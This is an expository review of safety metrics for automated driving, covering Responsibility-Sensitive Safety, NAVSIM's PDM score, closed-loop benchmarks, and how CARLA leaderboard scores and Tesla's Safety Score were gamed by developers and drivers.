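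This approach moves all the uncertainty into the choice of domain. It is easier to audit than a formula with many probabilities, and it lets developers begin with cautious domains and add faster ones later. But the guarantee depends on the car identifying its domain correctly. If a car has selected the dry-road domain and meets black ice, its safety proof doesn't apply to the road it is on. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of switching between domains to future work.

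### From an envelope to a score

Engineers can also use RSS to score driving. Hasuo describes the simplest version, in which the score is the margin by which a car satisfies the RSS condition. The margin is negative when the car violates the condition. For car-following, the margin is the actual gap minus the required gap. An analyst can then report the lowest margin on a journey, or the violation rate, which is the share of time or encounters in which the margin is negative.

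Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, use the RSS distance to define danger in 24 motorway scenarios from an international standard for testing automated vehicles, so that software can search driving logs for these scenarios. With the RSS distance, they had few parameters to tune, and their method detected nearly all the disturbances in the dataset they tested. They deliberately left out the notion of responsibility.

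This simplification is sensible for searching logs, but it makes the numbers hard to interpret as safety scores. With the example's values, the required distance is 10.6 metres at 5 m/s and 102.8 metres at 30 m/s. A margin of −10 metres can therefore mean that a car is half a metre from the one ahead in a slow queue or 93 metres from it on a motorway, and a violation rate counts both cases equally.

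A measure based on negative margins also counts cars that are doing what RSS requires. In Hasuo's definition, a car complies if its distance is safe or if it is carrying out a proper response that began from a safe distance. A car that responds correctly when the car ahead brakes may therefore have a negative margin for several seconds without breaking any rule. Hasuo mentions more elaborate scores that consider whether the car responded when it needed to.

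The margin also does not show which vehicle created the danger. A 10-metre gap at 20 m/s gives a margin of −46.5 metres whether the follower closed the gap or the leader cut in. The same software would therefore score worse in a city where drivers often cut in, even if it responded perfectly each time.

### Blame and harm

Adding responsibility back solves that problem but creates another, because a car can be blameless in a fatal crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may keep its normal speed on the assumption that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If he steps out when the car is too close to stop and it hits him, the car is not responsible.

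Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h), which responds after 1 second and brakes at 8 m/s². The car hits the pedestrian at 10 m/s. If it had been travelling at 10 m/s when the pedestrian stepped out, it would have stopped after 16.3 metres, before reaching them. Slowing down near people at the kerb would prevent some injuries, but RSS doesn't require it here, and it wouldn't improve a score based on blame.

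A car can even contribute to crashes repeatedly without being responsible for any of them under RSS. When two cars travel in the same direction, the front car's duty to the one behind is to brake no harder than b_max. If faulty software often makes the front car brake hard, but within that limit, for obstacles that aren't there, drivers behind may keep running into it, and under RSS each of them is at fault for following too closely.

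A crash can also happen without either party being responsible. A car is following another at a safe distance when the one in front swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary car. The follower is too close to stop, and traffic alongside prevents it from steering away. RSS allows the follower to assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from what is ahead. The driver who swerves isn't keeping that distance, but he isn't in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the blame is unclear. Their utopia result still holds because it assumes that everyone follows the rules, and the driver who swerves does not.

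Hasuo sees RSS's clear boundary of responsibility as one of its main attractions. Manufacturers currently face unpredictable liability, which may discourage them from deploying automated cars. Some critics concluded that RSS was meant to protect manufacturers from legal claims. Shashua calls this a misunderstanding in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*.

The fifth rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires a car to prevent a crash that someone else is causing, if it can, and the fourth requires it to be careful where its view is blocked. But the fifth rule applies only once a situation is dangerous, and the fourth doesn't help a pedestrian standing in plain sight. A fleet can drive blamelessly and still have a high injury rate, so anyone assessing it has to count the injuries as well.

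### Machine-checked proofs and runtime switches

The original proofs were on paper, where mistakes are easy to overlook. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the lengthwise rules with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. They proved that the distances prevent collisions between cars travelling in the same direction and between cars approaching each other. They also proved that the distances are minimal, meaning that with any shorter gap, some permitted behaviour ends in a crash. Anyone who finds RSS too cautious therefore has to dispute the braking, acceleration or response time it assumes.

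Strauss and Mitsch then produced Python code that inherits the proof, together with a monitor that detects departures from the verified rules. In one simulation, a faulty controller accelerated for one time step too long and caused a crash. The monitor raised an alarm early enough that a proper response would have prevented it. Their model leaves out tyre friction, which would make the equations much harder to solve. They also left sideways movement to later research, since a car can change its sideways direction without first stopping, as a gear change requires.

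A proof about the RSS rules does not show that a particular car obeys them. Driving software contains neural networks and other components too complex to verify fully. Engineers can instead use RSS to decide when to switch software during driving. The complex software drives most of the time, and when the distance is about to become unsafe, a monitor switches control to a much simpler program that carries out the proper response. The safety proof then depends only on the monitor and the simple program.

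In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues proved that such an arrangement is safe and added a second layer for when an assumption fails. In their test case, a car has to pull over and stop at a chosen place. The first rule guarantees that it gets there without a collision if the other cars keep a constant speed. If one of them changes speed, the system falls back on the ordinary RSS distance, which guarantees only that the car doesn't collide. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) addresses the same problem with a different method, in which engineers start from a simple model and add detail in steps.

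The fallback is better than a single proof that fails all at once, although its last layer still depends on assumptions. Coverage is a harder problem because every type of encounter needs its own rule and proof, and Hasuo describes the number of types as huge. He still thinks the work is worthwhile, because a proved rule stays proved and the collection can only grow. Where no rule exists yet, the complex software runs without the guarantee.

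### IEEE 2846 and current use

The engineering association IEEE has standardised the assumptions rather than the formula. IEEE 2846, published in April 2022, lists behaviours of other road users, such as braking by the car ahead, that developers must at least consider in certain scenarios. Developers may use RSS or any other safety model. According to the scope statement on the working group's web page, *WG*, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

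IEEE (2026) reports two additions. IEEE 3321, a guide from April 2025, helps developers decide which assumptions apply at each stage of an encounter and how to find and check values for them. IEEE 2846a, an amendment from May 2026, covers more scenarios and types of road user. The working group's eight voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber but not Mobileye, which invented RSS, so interest in common assumptions extends well beyond that company. These efforts still fall short of the request by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues for regulators to fix the values.

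Mobileye's own vehicles use a driving policy based on RSS, according to its *Responsibility sensitive safety unwritten rules of the road*. The company plans to open a robotaxi service in an American city in 2027 (Popa, 2026, *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*). If it publishes crash data as Waymo does, outsiders will be able to compare the crash record of an RSS-based fleet with that of human drivers.

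Such comparisons are still necessary despite the proof. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) still describes how safe is safe enough as an unsettled question, and it discusses the average time between failures as one benchmark. Mobileye also separates perception failures from driving-policy failures. RSS addresses driving-policy failures, and *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that even its first rule offers no guarantee if the sensors miss the car ahead.

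Researchers have also adapted RSS to uses far from its original purpose. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. Sending data to and from these computers can lengthen the response time. In the 20 m/s example, an extra tenth of a second adds 3.3 metres to the required distance.

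*ScenePilot* (2026) uses RSS to generate difficult test scenarios in simulation. The usual RSS distances would rule out many situations that a car could physically survive, so the method replaces them with distances closer to the physical limit. It combines the resulting margins with TTC into a single safety score, then searches for scenarios in which a crash is avoidable but the driving software fails to avoid it.

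## Scores that combine several measures

*ScenePilot*'s safety score is a composite score, a single number calculated from several measures. Researchers build composites because no single measure describes a whole drive. For example, a car may have an excellent time-to-collision (TTC) record because it hardly moves. It is hard to decide how much progress, if any, should make up for a loss of safety.

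### Sums and gates

The simplest composite score is a weighted sum. Suppose a driving test gives half its marks for avoiding collisions and half for progress. A car that reaches its destination quickly but hits a cyclist on the way scores 0.5, and so does a car that never moves. A gain on one measure can offset a loss on another, and the weights determine how large that gain must be.

A gate is a factor that multiplies the rest of the score. It equals 1 if the car follows a rule, and zero or a fraction if the car breaks it. If a collision sets the gate to zero, a car that hits a cyclist scores zero, however quickly it arrived. But a gate of zero also erases every other difference between cars that break the rule, so a car that grazes a cyclist at walking pace scores the same as one that kills someone.

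### The PDM Score

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name that uses both methods. Driving software receives sensor data from a recorded moment in real traffic and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car does. This is open-loop testing, because the software never has to respond to the results of its own errors, whereas in closed-loop testing it keeps driving and the errors accumulate.

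Each path receives a PDM Score, named after a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model:

$$\text{PDM Score}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12}.$$

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define the parts:

- NC is the collision gate. It is zero if the car is at fault in a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, and 0.5 if it hits one static object, such as a traffic cone.
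- DAC is the drivable-area gate. It is zero if any corner of the car leaves the lanes, junctions and parking areas.
- TTC is 1 if the time-to-collision stays above 0.9 seconds, and zero otherwise.
- C, for comfort, is 1 if acceleration and similar quantities stay within set limits, and zero otherwise.
- EP, for ego progress, is the distance covered along the route, as a fraction of what a version of the planner called PDM-Closed could have covered without a collision or leaving the road.

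Like any fixed time threshold, the TTC check is too lenient at high closing speeds. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, a car with a TTC just above 0.9 seconds passes, although it would have to brake at an unachievable 11 m/s² to avoid a collision. The collision gate also does not count most impacts from behind, because the recorded cars cannot react. A car that brakes for no reason may therefore lose only some points for progress and comfort.

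### A tie at 7/12

The formula can give the same score to a car that nearly collides and a car that stays where it is. Suppose two paths pass both gates and get full marks for comfort. The first fails the TTC check but makes full progress, so it scores (0 + 2 + 5)/12 = 7/12. The second passes the check but makes no progress, so it scores (5 + 2 + 0)/12 = 7/12.

If comfort also differs, the riskier path can score higher. A driver might brake hard to a standstill instead of squeezing past a van. That path passes the TTC check but may score zero for comfort and progress, for a total of 5/12. Squeezing past smoothly with a TTC of 0.8 seconds fails the check but scores 7/12.

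The stationary car would have scored zero under the older closed-loop score of nuPlan, the dataset and simulator from which NAVSIM takes its recordings. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, list an extra gate in that score that is zero if the car makes less than 20% of the human driver's progress. They left the gate out when they built PDM-Closed because a planner has no data on how far a human would have driven. NAVSIM adopted the planner's scoring function without the gate, although its recordings of human drivers contain the information needed to calculate it.

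The weights have a similar history. *NAVSIM* takes them from PDM-Closed and the 2023 nuPlan Challenge, and defends them by noting that the top three entries in its own 2024 competition would have kept their places with equal weights. This suggests that the weights did not decide the competition, but it doesn't show that they reflect how much harm a near-collision does. With equal weights, the paths would also still tie, at 2/3 each.

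Changing the weights changes how the car drives. In *Driving on Registers*, Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) built a planner called DrivoR that predicts each part of the score for many candidate paths and picks the path with the best total. When they tuned the weights for a more difficult test, the car drove more safely and comfortably but made less progress. Predicting the parts separately also gave a higher average PDM Score than predicting only the total (90.0 against 88.2, out of 100).

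### Trading one scene against another

A gate prevents trade-offs only within a single scene. NAVSIM averages the scores over about 12,000 scenes, so, as in a weighted sum, gains in some scenes can offset collisions in others. If a system that usually scores 94 collides in one more scene out of every hundred, its average falls by 0.94 points. It can recover that loss by making about 2.3 percentage points more progress in the other scenes.

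Kirby and colleagues' results include an example of this. The table shows average marks, with 100 as the maximum.

| | Collision gate | Drivable area | TTC | Comfort | Progress | PDM Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| DrivoR | 99.1 | 99.2 | 96.9 | 100 | 91.6 | 94.6 |
| PDM-Closed | 94.6 | 99.8 | 89.9 | 86.9 | 99.9 | 89.1 |

DrivoR's total score almost matches the human driver's, but DrivoR lost points for at-fault collisions in at least a hundred scenes, while the human lost none. DrivoR gained about 1.7 points from its extra progress and would have scored about 93 without them.

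The human driver's perfect safety marks partly reflect how Dauner and colleagues selected the scenes. They removed scenes in which the human scored below 80, mostly because of errors in the data, such as a misplaced outline of another vehicle. They also removed scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. The remaining scenes are harder than ordinary driving, so the collision marks can't be read as crash rates.

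Readers can't reconstruct the total from the published averages either. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) points out that NAVSIM multiplies the gates within each scene before it averages across scenes. Suppose two systems each drive ten scenes, collide once and leave the road once, so both average 90% on each gate. If the first system makes both errors in the same scene and the second makes them in different scenes, the first scores zero in one scene and the second scores zero in two.

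### The extended score and its human filter

The second version of NAVSIM uses an extended score, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, calculate from nine parts. It adds gates for driving direction and traffic lights, and replaces the single comfort part with lane keeping (LK) and two measures of smoothness (HC and EC):

$$\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\text{DDC}\times\text{TLC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+2\,\text{LK}+2\,\text{HC}+2\,\text{EC}}{16}.$$

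TTC and progress still have equal weights, so the two paths still tie. Each now scores 11/16, with full marks for everything else.

The main novelty is a filter that waives a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. *Latent-WAM++* (2026) gives it as a formula for each part m of the score:

$$\tilde m=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m(\text{human})=0\\ m(\text{software}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

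Cao and colleagues introduced the filter because some apparent violations are errors in the data and others are sensible, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get around a parked lorry. The first version of NAVSIM left out traffic lights because its data often made it look as if the human had run a red light. With the filter, such an error no longer counts against software that drives through the same light.

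The filter cannot distinguish an error in the data from a mistake by the driver. If the human ran a red light, software that also runs it keeps full marks. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may miss important failures, since people don't always drive safely. The formula also has an odd effect on the driving-direction score, which is 0.5 for a milder violation and zero for a serious one. If the human commits the milder violation, the filter does not apply, so software that copies the manoeuvre is penalised. If the human goes far enough into oncoming traffic to score zero, the filter waives the penalty for any path the software takes.

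Small changes to the calculation also make published results hard to compare. *DriveFuture* (2026) reports extended scores calculated before and after a correction to the filter, and gives them separate names. Cao and colleagues warn that even a newer version of a standard software library can change the result. The Autoware Foundation, which maintains open-source driving software, uses the score outside the benchmark, in an analysis tool with the same default weights.

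The extended score on NAVSIM's official leaderboard also includes a second stage, because software that performs well in a recorded scene may fail once it has drifted slightly off course. For this stage, Cao and colleagues generated artificial camera images from positions near where the human driver ended up. They score the software from each position, giving most weight to those closest to the end of its own planned path, and multiply the result by its score in the original scene.

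As of March 2026, PDM-Closed led the comparison with 56.6 points, ahead of DrivoR with 54.5 and SimScale with 53.2. PDM-Closed receives the true positions of other road users, whereas DrivoR and SimScale work from camera images. Even so, PDM-Closed failed the time-to-collision (TTC) check in 6.5% of the original scenes, compared with 0.5% for SimScale. It made up for this with full marks for progress, compared with 69.6 for SimScale. Full marks are expected because NAVSIM measures progress against what PDM-Closed itself could achieve.

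### NAVSIM against a closed-loop benchmark

An open-loop score is useful only if it predicts how well software drives when its errors accumulate. Cao and colleagues tested their score on 83 planners in nuPlan's simulator. Its correlation with nuPlan's closed-loop score was 0.89 when the second stage was included and 0.83 when it wasn't. However, nuPlan's score consists of nearly the same parts with nearly the same weights, so the two would tend to agree even if neither measured safety well. Cao and colleagues don't claim that their score predicts performance on real roads.

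Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator, provides a more independent check. It has 220 short routes, other traffic that reacts to the car, and a driving score that multiplies the share of a route completed by penalties for violations. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for 15 systems and found complete figures for eight. The table lists those eight by driving score. The last two rows show how closely each column's ranking matches the ranking by driving score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

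| | PDM Score | Collision gate | TTC | Progress | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 95.7 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 94.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| **SafeDrive** | 91.6 | **99.5** | **97.2** | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 94.9 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 94.6 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
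| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 92.9 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Rank correlation, all eight | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.83 | |
| Rank correlation without SafeDrive | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.89 | |

The PDM Score predicts the driving score much better than an older measure, the distance between a planned path and the human driver's. Wang and colleagues found no significant relationship between that distance and the driving score across seven systems. But the collision-related parts of the PDM Score predict the driving score less well than progress does. SafeDrive, for example, scores best on both gates and on time to collision (TTC) but ranks only fifth by driving score.

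Eight systems are too few to say how large this difference is. A standard approximation puts the true correlation between about −0.4 and 0.9 for the collision gate, and between about 0.3 and 0.97 for progress. Much of the difference comes from SafeDrive alone, as the last row shows. The correlation for the whole score is also sensitive to a single value. Kirby and colleagues list VADv2 with a PDM Score of 86.2 instead of 89.3, which would lower the correlation from 0.90 to 0.71. The higher PDM Score is probably the right one to use, since it comes from the same paper as VADv2's driving score.

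The collision marks are also very close together, with six of the eight systems between 98.1 and 98.6. *NAVSIM* reports differences of up to 0.3 points between training runs of the same system. Driving scores vary by about 5 points between runs. The narrow range of collision marks and the noise could make even a strong relationship with closed-loop driving look weak.

Wang and colleagues also tried simpler formulas. Multiplying the two gates by progress, without TTC or comfort, gives the same correlation of 0.90. So does multiplying the drivable-area gate by progress, which leaves out collisions. With eight systems, many formulas produce equally good rankings, so the comparison can't show which formula is best or that a driving benchmark can ignore collisions.

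### Slowness in the closed-loop score

Wang and colleagues blame SafeDrive's low rank on its caution, which they say brings it penalties for driving too slowly. But elsewhere they say their driving scores come from a version of the test that reports slowness separately. If so, those penalties can't have lowered SafeDrive's score. Hydra-NeXt scores 73.9 in that version and 65.9 in the one that includes the penalties. This 8-point difference is larger than the 7-point gap between Hydra-NeXt and SafeDrive, so if SafeDrive's published score came from the stricter version, that alone could explain its rank.

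Caution can lower the driving score even without a penalty for slowness, because the score depends on how much of each route the car completes. A car that keeps waiting for a larger gap in traffic may run out of time. Wang and colleagues suggest that small delays build up, for example when a slightly slow car misses a green light. NAVSIM's four-second scenes are too short to capture this.

Progress therefore counts in both benchmarks, so some of the correlation between them comes from how they are built. The comparison shows that systems that make good progress in NAVSIM tend to get high driving scores in Bench2Drive, but it doesn't show that they crash less. Testing that would require comparing NAVSIM's collision scores with the number of collisions in closed-loop driving.

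### A composite for real traffic

The collision hazard measure that Antonsson developed at Streetscope is meant for real traffic. It combines speed and distance without any explicit weights. If v is the relative speed of two road users and d the distance between them, the basic version is

$$\text{hazard}=\frac{v^2}{d}.$$

When one vehicle heads straight for another, this is twice the required deceleration. In the earlier example of two encounters with the same TTC of 2 seconds, the slow one scores 2.5 and the fast one 15.

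The exponents in the formula act as weights, so doubling the speed raises the hazard as much as cutting the distance to a quarter. Antonsson squared the speed to reflect the energy of a collision, which is a good reason to weight speed heavily. But energy determines only how severe a collision would be, and the formula combines severity with likelihood in a fixed way.

This measure can give a safe situation a higher score than a dangerous one. Antonsson illustrates it with a car driving past a pedestrian one metre away, so the speed includes motion past someone as well as towards them. On that basis, two cars safely passing in opposite lanes, each at 15 metres per second and 1.5 metres apart, score 30²/1.5 = 600. A car approaching a stationary car at 15 metres per second from 10 metres away scores only 22.5, although it is too close to stop in time.

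Antonsson argues that his measure, unlike TTC, always gives a higher value to a more severe hazard. This is true by definition if severity means v²/d, but crash data are needed to show whether the measure matches real harm. He promises a comparison with crash records in a later publication, along with versions of the measure that account for road grip and for how well each road user can manoeuvre. His demonstration uses two thresholds to divide encounters into safe, hazardous and unsafe. He set them arbitrarily as an illustration and expects regulators to choose the real ones.

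## What happens when a score becomes a target

The weights and thresholds in a score matter more once a ranking, an insurance premium or a permit depends on it, because people then have a reason to raise the number itself. Goodhart's law describes what tends to follow: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart formulated the law for monetary policy in the 1970s, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern generalised it in 1997 in these words, which Vice's *Tesla Rolls Out Janky Safety Score for Beta Testing Wannabes* quotes.

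A safety measure is useful because it tends to rise and fall with crash risk, but analysts usually establish that link among drivers who aren't trying to influence the measure. Hard braking is a sign of danger because drivers who brake hard have often followed too closely or noticed something late. If an insurer starts charging for it, one driver may leave more space and another may stop braking for yellow lights. Both will record less hard braking, but only the first has become safer.

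Developers can raise a safety score in three ways without making the driving safer. They can find behaviour that the formula happens to reward. They can improve what the score measures while making something it doesn't measure worse. Or they can leave the driving as it is and change which miles and events count.

### Stopping early in CARLA

The clearest case of exploiting a scoring formula comes from the public leaderboard for driving software in the CARLA simulator. In version 2.0, the software drives routes of roughly 10 kilometres, each with around a hundred staged difficulties, such as a blocked lane or a pedestrian stepping out. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, hitting a pedestrian multiplies this factor by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and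 running a red light by 0.7, so two collisions with vehicles reduce the score to 36% of what it would otherwise be.

The completed share grows steadily with distance, while the penalties compound. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out what this means for a car that breaks rules at a constant rate. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres, x the fraction that the car drives, and I the factor by which an average kilometre multiplies the penalty. The expected score is

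$$S(x)=100\,x\,I^{xL}.$$

The logarithm of the score has the slope 1/x + L ln I. Setting this to zero gives the fraction with the highest score:

$$x^*=-\frac{1}{L\ln I}.$$

Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated L = 10.295 and I = 0.43 for their own driving model, TransFuser++. These values give a best fraction of 0.115, so the car would score highest by stopping after 1.18 kilometres. The table shows the formula's results for other distances.

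| Distance driven | Share of route | Penalty factor | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 4.9% | 0.66 | 3.2 |
| 1.18 km | 11.5% | 0.37 | 4.2 |
| 2 km | 19.4% | 0.18 | 3.6 |
| 5 km | 48.6% | 0.015 | 0.7 |
| 10.295 km | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

A car gets its highest score by stopping after a distance of −1/ln I. That distance doesn't depend on the length of the route, so on a longer route the car only leaves more of it undriven. On a route of this length, stopping early raises the score whenever I is below 0.907, which is true of a car that hits another vehicle once every 5 kilometres.

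Because L and I were only estimates, Zimmerlin and colleagues programmed the car to stop after 1.5 kilometres. They tested it on CARLA's 20 official validation routes. Without early stopping, the model completed 68.5% of the distance on average and scored 0.96. With it, the same model completed 11.5% and scored 5.10. (The 0.96 is well above what the formula predicts, presumably because a few routes with little trouble pull up the average.)

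The score also no longer showed which software was better. A second version of the model, trained without any data from the test town, scored 1.08 without early stopping, slightly more than the fully trained version. With early stopping, it scored 3.73, nearly four times the fully trained version's score without early stopping.

On the official leaderboard, the best entry that Zimmerlin and colleagues list completed only 18.1% of the distance, and their own finished second with 11.8%. They conclude that all the good entries stopped early, deliberately or not. CARLA's organisers later confirmed that participants had discovered the strategy of stopping early, and wrote that the aim had become finding the best moment to stop instead of improving the software. Low completion alone would not have shown that the stops were deliberate, because cars can also get stuck.

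### Two repairs to the driving score

Zimmerlin and colleagues propose replacing the accumulated penalty with the penalty per kilometre. The score becomes 100·x·I, which rises in proportion to distance. At I = 0.43, a car would score 43 for completing the route and 4.9 for stopping at 1.18 kilometres. To keep scores in the familiar low range, they also increased the penalty for each infraction, so that hitting a pedestrian multiplies the factor by 0.1 instead of 0.5.

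*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) reports a normalised score of 4.94 for the model that keeps driving. The averages that Zimmerlin and colleagues report for the early-stopping version imply a normalised score of only about 2. The version trained without the test town gets 2.12 when it keeps driving, so the normalised score also separates the two versions that had about the same score under the old measure.

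CARLA chose a different repair. Since version 2.1, introduced in March 2025, the penalty factor in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* has been

$$P=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j},$$

where n is the number of infractions of each type and c is a coefficient, such as 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for hitting a vehicle. One pedestrian collision still halves the score. Ten of them now leave 9% of it, whereas the old formula left 0.1%.

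The organisers call the new penalty linear, although only the denominator of the fraction is linear. If infractions come at a constant rate, the score now always rises with distance, but it levels off. A car that hits 1.65 vehicles per kilometre, equivalent to I = 0.43, would score 4.9 if it stopped at 1.18 kilometres and 7.7 if it finished, so driving almost nine times as far raises the score by about 60%.

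Stopping early can still raise the score when one part of a route is more dangerous than the rest. A car that has driven half the route without an infraction has 50 points. If it can expect two vehicle collisions in a harder second half, finishing would lower its score to 100/2.4, or about 42. The normalised score is more robust in this example, since finishing would raise it from 50 to about 91 with the original penalties and to about 66 with the heavier ones. Exploiting the version 2.1 formula is harder than setting one stopping distance for every route, because a developer would need to know where the hard part begins.

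### Tesla's Safety Score and the yellow light

A formula can also work as intended and still encourage dangerous behaviour that it doesn't measure. Tesla's Safety Score rates human drivers from 0 to 100 using data from their cars. When it came out in September 2021, owners needed a high score to get early access to Full Self-Driving software, and those with 100 were likely to get it first. Tesla now also uses the score to set insurance premiums in many states.

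The first version, which Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* documents, predicted the number of collisions per million miles from five factors:

$$\text{PCF}=0.683\times1.0145^{W}\times1.127^{B}\times1.0196^{T}\times1.0014^{F}\times1.318^{D},$$

$$\text{Safety Score}=115.4-22.5\times\text{PCF}.$$

W is the number of forward collision warnings per 1,000 miles, and B, T and F are percentages for hard braking, aggressive turning and unsafe following. D is 1 if the car switched off its driver assistance because the driver wasn't paying attention, and 0 otherwise. A driver with zero on all five measures scores 100, and the first percentage point of hard braking lowers the score by about 2 points.

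Hard braking means slowing at more than 0.3 g, or 2.9 m/s². A driver approaching a junction at 15 metres per second needs more than 38 metres to stop without braking hard. If the light turns yellow when the car is 30 metres away, the driver loses points for stopping but not for driving through.

Drivers reported that unsafe driving could protect or raise their scores. Teslarati quotes an owner who lost points for stopping hard at two yellow lights but not for speeding up at another, which she felt was more dangerous. In Business Insider's *Tesla's new software update can grade your driving skills*, a user says that "running yellow lights" and "rolling through stop signs" had raised his score. A driver quoted by Vice said he had improved his by not braking for a cyclist who was crossing against a red light. Loveday (2021), in *Tesla Safety Score*, describes a video in which a Tesla owner loses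 points for braking but not for speeding, ignoring red lights or failing to signal.

These are anecdotes, mostly from social media, and Business Insider had not confirmed its user's account. Some may be jokes or exaggerations, and they don't show how many people drove this way or whether it caused any crashes. But the incentive they describe is credible, because the formula Tesla had published contained nothing about traffic lights or speed.

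Drivers could also raise their score by adding gentle braking, because the hard-braking percentage is the time spent braking above 0.3 g divided by the time spent braking above 0.1 g. In the forum thread *the unsafe braking score I receive for actually stopping for yellow lights*, one owner recommends going for another drive after a hard stop. Two seconds of hard braking in 40 seconds of braking is 5%, which gives a score of 87 if everything else is perfect. Another minute of gentle braking lowers the percentage to 2% and raises the score to 96. That may be why the driver who said he hadn't braked for the cyclist was also going round the block a few times before heading home. The ratio also penalizes drivers who look far ahead and rarely need the brakes, since a single emergency stop can make up most of their braking for the day.

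Version 2.0 of Tesla's score no longer counts hard braking when the car detects a yellow light, and it penalises driving above 85 miles per hour or without a seat belt (Loveday, 2023, *Tesla's Safety Score 2.0 Updates Make System More Fair For Insurance*). Drive Tesla Canada links the yellow-light exemption to the complaint that the score encouraged people to drive through yellow lights.

The exemption removes much of that incentive, but it works only on cars with newer computers, and it fails if the cameras don't detect the light, as in bad weather. It also excuses a driver who brakes hard because he approached the junction too fast. Braking hard for a cyclist still lowers the score. The current version, 3.0, still has no factor for red lights, stop signs or turn signals. The penalty for hard braking has also risen. If Tesla still measures hard braking as the same percentage, the first percentage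 point now lowers the score by about 5 points.

### Driving software with the same blind spots

Developers of driving software can respond to a benchmark in much the same way. Gerstenecker and colleagues report that the first CARLA leaderboard did not penalise slow driving. At low speeds, pedestrians hardly affected the result, and software could ignore stop signs. An earlier planner, PlanT, matched the expert program it had learned from while driving unnaturally slowly and ignoring both pedestrians and stop signs. Its designers had left pedestrians out of its input. PlanT learned by imitation and had no score to maximise, so its designers, rather than the planner, adapted to the benchmark. Leaderboard 2.0 enforces higher speeds, and PlanT's successor receives the positions of pedestrians and stop signs.

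A training reward based on time-to-collision (TTC) would have a similar loophole. TTC does not capture tailgating at a steady speed, so software rewarded for a high TTC could match the speed of the car ahead and stay close behind it. Developers would have to add a penalty for short gaps to prevent this.

### Miles that score 100 by rule

Version 3.0 of the Safety Score shows how a score can rise because of a change in what it counts. Tesla North's *Tesla Insurance Update* (2026) reports that Tesla introduced it in April 2026 for new policies in six states. It gives a score of 100 to every mile driven with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. If f is the share of miles driven with FSD, the combined score is

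$$100f+(1-f)\times\text{manual score}.$$

A driver with a manual score of 70 who uses FSD for half the miles gets a combined score of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 70 = 85. Using it for five miles in six would raise the combined score to 95, even if the driver's own driving did not improve. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance* explains that the combined score determines the next month's premium. Tesla sells the software, insures the car and decides how the software's miles count.

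Tesla's *Safety Score* gives "ensuring your score focuses on your manual driving behavior" as the reason for calculating the safety factors only from miles without FSD. This is a good reason to leave FSD miles out of the manual score, since a driver shouldn't lose points for what the software does. Version 2.2 left them out by weighting the average by manual miles alone. But this reason doesn't explain why FSD miles should count as 100 in the combined score.

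In the version 3.0 formula, a score of 100 corresponds to 0.33 predicted collisions per million miles, the rate for a manual driver with no recorded faults. A score of 70 corresponds to 0.85. Whether 100 is too high for FSD miles depends on how often cars crash with FSD engaged. Notebookcheck reports that the insurer Lemonade, working with Tesla, has halved its average premium for FSD miles. If the lower premium reflected half as many collisions, FSD miles should score about 94 for a driver whose manual score is 70, and slightly more than 100 for a driver whose manual score is 90, which Tesla assumes for new customers.

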